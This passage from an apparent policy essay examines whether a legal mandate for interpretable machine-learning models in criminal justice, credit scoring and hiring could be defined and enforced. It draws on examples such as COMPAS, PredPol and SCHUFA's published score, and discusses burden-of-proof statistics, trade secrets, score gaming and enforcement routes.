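Suppose two 30-year-old men each commit 20 offences. Police solve one in ten offences in the first man's district and one in five in the second's, so the first man has two priors and the second has four. The list predicts no arrest for the first and arrest for the second. If the districts differ in racial make-up, the list will turn a difference in policing into a difference in predicted risk between racial groups. Checking the predictions against later arrests would not reveal the problem, because the police are also twice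 as likely to catch the second man next time. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* acknowledges this danger of carrying bias in past data into the future.

Publishing a description of an algorithm can help outsiders demonstrate a fault in its data, as happened with PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur. According to Washington Monthly, the company published a general description of its algorithm in 2016, and researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group then rebuilt it and tested it on police records. Even when crime was spread evenly across a city, the algorithm sent police to areas that the records already overrepresented. The researchers found this by running the algorithm, which they could not have done without the description.

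Measuring unequal outcomes requires data about groups. Suppose that in one county 30% of Black defendants and 15% of white defendants have more than three priors on file, while in another county the figure is 20% for both groups. The rule "more than 3 priors → arrest" would produce a gap of 15 percentage points in the first county and none in the second. An auditor who had only the rule could not tell which county had the gap. ProPublica's reporters didn't have the formula for COMPAS, but they had data on race, scores and outcomes, so they could measure the racial gap in scores among people who didn't reoffend.

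An auditor with both the rules and the group data can also look for the cause of the gap. Removing the rule about priors and rerunning the list would show how much of the gap came from that rule and how much accuracy the county would lose without it. The auditor could run similar tests on a black box, but might have to choose among hundreds of inputs that affect one another.

Data on group membership are often the harder part to get. Blattner and colleagues had to estimate race in their credit card data, and such estimates are sometimes wrong. A readable model can't supply that information, but it can make it harder for a lender to deny knowing that its scorecard deducted points for certain postcodes. This matters more now that the main US credit regulation covers only intentional discrimination.

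## Can an interpretable-model mandate be written and enforced?

Auditors can examine a readable model only if an organisation uses one, and a mandate is meant to make more organisations do so. A lender's lawyers would soon ask what "interpretable" and "the same level of performance" mean in Rudin's one-sentence version. Rudin says that interpretability can't have a single definition for every field, and sets no margin or method for comparing performance. A statute would have to define both terms in a way that a lender could apply before building a model and a court could apply afterwards.

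### Defining an interpretable model

Legislators would find little to copy in existing rules. *Transparent AI* (2025) reports that most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate a model's explainability or which measures to use. Legislators could define an interpretable model by listing approved types, limiting its size, or testing whether people can predict its output, but each definition would allow some models that hardly anyone can follow.

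| Definition | A model that would pass but is hard to follow |
|---|---|
| Approved types, such as weighted sums and decision trees | A weighted sum of 518 inputs |
| At most ten inputs | A three-line scorecard in which one line is a "stability index" from a neural network |
| Users correctly guess at least 90% of decisions | Several hundred decision trees that approve 95% of applicants |

A list is the easiest to apply, because a lender knows in advance whether its model is on it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, give the example of a law school that admits everyone for whom

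admission test score ÷ 100 + grade average ÷ 2 > 3.5

An applicant with a test score of 175 and a grade average of 3.8 can calculate their result, 3.65, before applying and know that the school will admit them. With 10,000 inputs, the formula would still be a weighted sum, but no applicant could use it. Garrett's definition in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) has the same gap, because it counts systems as interpretable if they set out the factors and weights behind their predictions, however many there are. A list of permitted model types would also go out of date. Federalist Society's *Opening the Black Box of Lending Compliance* argues that good regulations don't need revising with every new technology. Under a list, someone who invented a new kind of readable model would have to wait for the legislature to add it.

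Size limits can be very strict. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) studies marketing policies that a company's representative can state in a single sentence. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Walter Zhang gives the example of a 10 percent discount for people who live in Philadelphia. A one-sentence limit would rule out even the scorecard in the three-lender example. A limit of ten inputs, however, would admit a neural network that combined those ten in thousands of ways. Limiting the number of terms doesn't ensure that people can understand a model either. The COMPAS violence formula has only five terms, but three of them are subscales built from 26 questionnaire items. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) requires people to be able to understand the variables as well as the model's structure. A statute could do the same, and exclude the stability index,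 by requiring every input to be a fact that the person can recognise and check, such as a missed payment.

A prediction test comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to achieve, and researchers have already used one in the apartment-price experiments. But if a lender approves 95% of applicants, anyone who always guesses "approved" will be right 95% of the time. Testing people on equal numbers of approvals and refusals would help. Even then, a black box could pass if it followed a simple pattern in most refusals and an obscure one in the rest, where explanations are needed most. The result also depends on who takes the test, because a bank's analysts would understand many models that its customers couldn't. According to The Regulatory Review, Garrett and Rudin call a model a black box if it is too complex for ordinary people to understand.

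For credit and parole, a combination of tests would probably work better than any single one. The law could require that people be able to recalculate their own result by hand, from a limited number of facts they recognise. SCHUFA says that consumers can do this with its new score without any statistical expertise. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a new credit card could affect the old score through six interacting factors. SCHUFA wanted to cut that to two or three, remove most interactions, and make each factor's risk move in only one direction. An inspector can check those constraints. A mandate covering medical images in hospitals would need a different definition, because nobody could recalculate the output of an image model like Rudin's bird network by hand.

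Drafters would also have to decide which people the rule protects. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) examines hybrid models, which send some cases to a readable component and the rest to a black box. For example, a lender could use a scorecard for 90% of applicants and a neural network for the 10% with unusual files, many of whom might be recent immigrants. The researchers propose measuring how unequally such a model distributes interpretability between groups. A simpler rule would treat the whole system as a black box if any refusal could come from the unreadable part. Custom models create a similar loophole. heise online reported that SCHUFA's plan for "one score for all" left out the models it builds for individual customers.

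### What counts as the same performance

Whether an interpretable-model mandate can be written and enforced depends first on how it measures a model's performance. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome, such as a default, above one who didn't. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black box would rank about 17 more correctly. The paper treats that difference as a real loss in performance. But a lender that refuses only the very riskiest applicants might make almost the same decisions with either model, and it is the decisions that affect applicants. A law could therefore require separate counts of wrongful refusals and bad loans.

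A comparison between models depends as much on the data as on the measure. SCHUFA expected its simpler model to distinguish good risks from bad ones about as well as the old scores did. According to heise online, dropping factors that were hard to explain reduced that ability somewhat, but newer data made up for the loss. The simple model would therefore match the complicated one it replaced, but it might not match a complicated model built on the same new data. If a statute didn't specify which comparison to use, both sides would have a good argument. The fair comparison trains both models on the same data and tests them on later cases that weren't used to train either.

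Even a perfect comparison of models depends on the outcomes in the records. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) shows that models can fit recorded outcomes equally well while implying different explanations of what produced them, and that collecting more records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Arrest records, for instance, can't distinguish a model of crime from a model of policing. Equal performance is therefore a reason to prefer the readable model, but that model may still be wrong about what produced the outcomes.

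#### A gap of 0.6 points

Suppose a lender's decision trees are right for 80.0% of test cases and the best scorecard for 79.4%. On 8% of cases, one model is right and the other wrong. In a test of 10,000 cases, only the trees are right 430 times and only the scorecard 370 times, which gives the difference of 60. A different sample of borrowers would have given a somewhat different result. The usual 95% margin of error is about

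1.96 × √(0.08 ÷ number of cases)

That is 0.55 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 1.24 for 2,000. The table shows what would happen under two possible rules about who has to prove what if tests of different sizes all found the same gap.

| Cases | Likely range of the trees' advantage, in points | Lender must prove that the trees are better | Regulator must prove that the scorecard is less than 1 point worse |
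|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.64 to 1.84 | Lender must switch | Lender keeps the trees |
| 10,000 | 0.05 to 1.15 | Lender keeps the trees | Lender keeps the trees |
| 40,000 | 0.32 to 0.88 | Lender keeps the trees | Lender must switch |

The models are the same in every row, but the verdict changes with the number of cases and the burden of proof. Lenders could exploit either rule. If the regulator has to prove its case, a lender gains by testing on too few borrowers. If the lender only has to prove some advantage, a large bank with a million cases could keep a black box that is better by a tenth of a point.

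A better rule would make the lender prove an advantage larger than a fixed margin, such as one point. The lender in the example would then have to switch in all three rows. Lenders would also have a reason to run large tests, since a small test could miss a real advantage. But switching despite a 0.6-point gap would mean 600 more mistakes per 100,000 applicants. A legislature might accept that for credit cards and choose a smaller margin where mistakes do more damage.

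Legal scholars mostly want to put the burden of proof on whoever prefers the black box. Babic and Cohen oppose a general requirement for interpretable models but would make them the default, "unless there is some evidence that an opaque model would be more suitable". In practice, this differs from Rudin's mandate mostly in how much evidence a lender needs to keep a black box. The test on 10,000 cases would probably count as "some evidence", though it falls well short of proving a one-point advantage. For organ transplants and criminal justice, Babic and Cohen would go further than Rudin and accept an interpretable model that was less accurate, perhaps much less.

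Taken literally, the mandate could also put a lender in violation for not using a scorecard that nobody had found yet. A statute could instead protect lenders that had searched seriously, using several specified methods, and documented the results. If someone later found a scorecard that matched the trees, the statute could give the lender a year to switch. Outsiders would rarely have the data to find one, so in credit supervisors would have to do it.

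### Trade secrets and lost investment

Companies worry that rivals will copy any model that people can read. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) accept that this fear may keep some companies using black boxes. They propose a way for a lender to keep an interpretable model secret while giving what they call completely faithful reasons for its decisions.

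Suppose a lender's model has a rule to refuse anyone with an income below $5,000. The lender tells a 19-year-old applicant that it refused them because their income is below $5,000 and they are 20 or younger. The model does refuse everyone who fits that description, but a rival reading the explanation can't tell that it also refuses older people with the same income. A program picks the extra conditions so that the description fits as few people as possible, and each explanation therefore reveals little about the model.

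This protects the lender but can mislead the applicant. The 19-year-old may wait two years, apply again with the same income and be refused again. Zhong and colleagues would warn applicants that there may be other reasons, but the warning doesn't reveal that age made no difference. They argue that the lender could have used separate rules for younger and older people without changing any decision, so the explanation is true of an equivalent model. A US regulator would probably be stricter, because lenders must name factors they actually scored. The extra condition could also make a lender appear to have discriminated by age. Rudin also criticises post-hoc explanations for naming conditions that the model never used.

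A mandate doesn't have to create this problem, since the law can require a model to be readable without requiring its owner to publish it. A lender could give the whole model to a supervisor and give each applicant only the calculation for their own file. SCHUFA says it has disclosed its scoring methods to the data protection authority. Heise online reported that, before SCHUFA published its formula, it had also begun showing the complete algorithm to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement.

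Publication may also harm companies less than they fear. A rival can now copy SCHUFA's points table, but not the records on about 68 million people that SCHUFA needs to apply it. Most banks are probably in a similar position, because their advantage lies in their data and customers. But the formula is much of what a vendor like the maker of COMPAS sells, since its clients fill in the questionnaires themselves. Rudin's lump-sum payment is a more realistic answer for such vendors.

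### Applicants who game the score

Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) reports that SCHUFA used to justify its secrecy as a way to prevent manipulation. People who know what earns points may collect them without becoming more likely to repay. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed. People can improve a well-designed score only by becoming more creditworthy, so publishing it encourages them to do so.

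That works well for missed payments, because the way to avoid losing points is to pay, but less well for inputs that predict repayment without causing it. Suppose 1,000 borrowers kept the same bank account and 2% of them default, while another 1,000 switched banks and 6% of them default. Once the score is public, 500 people who would have switched stay with their bank to keep the points, but they are as likely to default as before. The group that stayed now has 1,500 people and 50 defaults, or 3.3%. The input has become a weaker predictor, and 500 people are keeping accounts they wanted to leave.

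Something like this may be happening in Germany, where some people who complained to consumer advice centres said they felt forced to choose providers and contracts with their SCHUFA score in mind, according to vzbv. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) points out that a model can be completely transparent without showing what causes the outcome. Rudin also acknowledges that the inputs to a recidivism model needn't reflect the causes of crime. Her answer to gaming therefore requires both a readable model and inputs that people can improve only by becoming better risks.

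Designers can remove some bad incentives. Every credit card inquiry through a comparison website used to count against a consumer. SCHUFA says its new score counts several inquiries within 28 days as one and gives inquiries about 20% of the weighting, down from 40% in the old bank score. Secrecy might have discouraged some gaming, but it would have made it harder for consumers to see that the score penalised them for shopping around.

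The objection is strongest for fraud detection, where some of the people being scored are trying to evade the model and can change their behaviour quickly. A mandate could exempt fraud detection, or let only supervisors see the model.

### Skills, delay and abandoned models

Rudin concedes that many organisations have nobody who can build an interpretable model. Buying one isn't always a solution, since some commercial software in 2017 produced decision trees that often did no better than those from a free 1984 method. A large bank could easily afford to hire a few specialists, but a credit union with 3,000 loans might reasonably give up on machine learning or buy whatever its vendor certified. It would make sense for vendors to carry most of the duty and for regulators to supply free software and a standard test.

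*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* finds that, for marketing policies, learning a simple policy directly from the data is more profitable than training a black box first and then simplifying it, which an organisation without specialists might be tempted to do.

Babic and Cohen also warn that banning the newest methods would be heavy-handed while people are still finding out which ones work best. A conditional mandate would ban much less, but it could still discourage companies from developing new models. A lender unsure it could prove a one-point advantage might never develop the model that would have had one. The disruption in credit would probably be limited, because interpretable models such as logistic regression are still widely used there, as *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) notes. A closely monitored trial period with a small number of applicants would let lenders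 test new models before having to prove an advantage.

Switching takes time even when the company wants to do it. SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of its industry-score customers had moved to the new score, including eight of the 100 largest. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval first, and the transition runs until the end of 2028, so a mandate that took effect within a year would be unrealistic for them.

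### Four routes to enforcement

A statute would reach the most organisations, including private lenders and employers, but it would need all the definitions above. US legislators have shown little interest in one so far. Garrett and Rudin found that ten states restrict how the police use facial recognition and that none of them requires an interpretable system, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review.

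Courts could impose part of a mandate on governments without new legislation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process*, Garrett (2025) argues that judges should consider whether a system is interpretable and reliable when people challenge its use under the US Constitution. The government must give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes away their liberty or property, and Garrett thinks a black box can't provide that notice. But court challenges are slow. Duke Law reports that police arrested Francisco Arteaga for robbery after a facial recognition match, and that he spent almost four years in detention awaiting trial before he won the right to information about the system. The argument also wouldn't help someone refused by a private bank, because it applies only to government decisions.

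Public procurement is probably the easiest place to start. A state buying a parole tool can require in the contract that the tool have no more than ten inputs, that the state may publish the points it assigns, and that staff be able to recalculate any score, without needing a definition of interpretability that suits every industry. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice, Garrett's research centre at Duke, pointed out in *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) that US federal procurement rules required agencies to show through tests that an AI system would deliver its expected benefits, but didn't deal with interpretability. The centre asked for the same kind of presumption that Garrett and Rudin propose. Procurement suits the case that worries Rudin most, proprietary scores in criminal justice, because the government is the customer, but procurement rules don't cover private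 credit or hiring.

False-advertising law, which Rudin suggested using against sellers of unnecessary black boxes, is the weakest of the routes. It generally targets misleading claims, and a vendor that advertises 80% accuracy has said nothing false even if a scorecard is just as accurate. The law would be more useful against a vendor that falsely claimed its model had to be complex or outperformed simpler methods. Even then, the deceived customer would be the court or bank that bought the model, so the prisoner or applicant it scored might have no claim.

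The reporting rule avoids the hardest drafting problems. The lender in the example would report 80.0% for its trees and 79.4% for the scorecard, the number of cases, and how often only one of the models was right. Nobody would have to decide whether 0.6 points counts as "the same". The law could name three or four interpretable methods that every lender has to try, and a poor choice of methods would do little harm, since no lender would have to give up its model. The main danger is that lenders would make only a token attempt at the scorecard. A supervisor could rerun the comparison on a sample of lenders' data, and regulators would have a specific statement to challenge if a report were false. After a few years, the reports would also show what margin a full mandate could reasonably use.

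### Language models in hiring and lending

A language model that reads job applications or loan files would fail every definition above, except perhaps a badly designed prediction test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls research on the inner workings of large models immature and "not yet a compliance instrument". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that, even for models anyone can download, researchers largely can't verify claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent. An employer could therefore hardly use its model's internal components to prove that the model ignored gender.

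A mandate would cover language models, and the difficult part would be comparing them with interpretable models. A lender could test a language model against a scorecard, since both predict who will repay. But an employer sees only how well the people it hires perform. It could instead check which model agrees more often with experienced recruiters, but that might favor the model that best imitates their prejudices. When a vendor replaces the language model with a new version, the old test results no longer apply.

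*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* argues that equipping a model to explain itself faithfully can improve its accuracy. That would strengthen the case for explanation duties, but faithful explanations do not make the model itself interpretable.

For now, a workable rule might let a language model extract the facts for a published scorecard but not make the decision. The law would have to treat the extraction as part of the system. Otherwise, an employer could have the language model produce a "suitability" rating and enter it in the scorecard as a fact. The rule could allow only facts that an applicant can confirm or correct, and require the employer to show them to the applicant before calculating the score.
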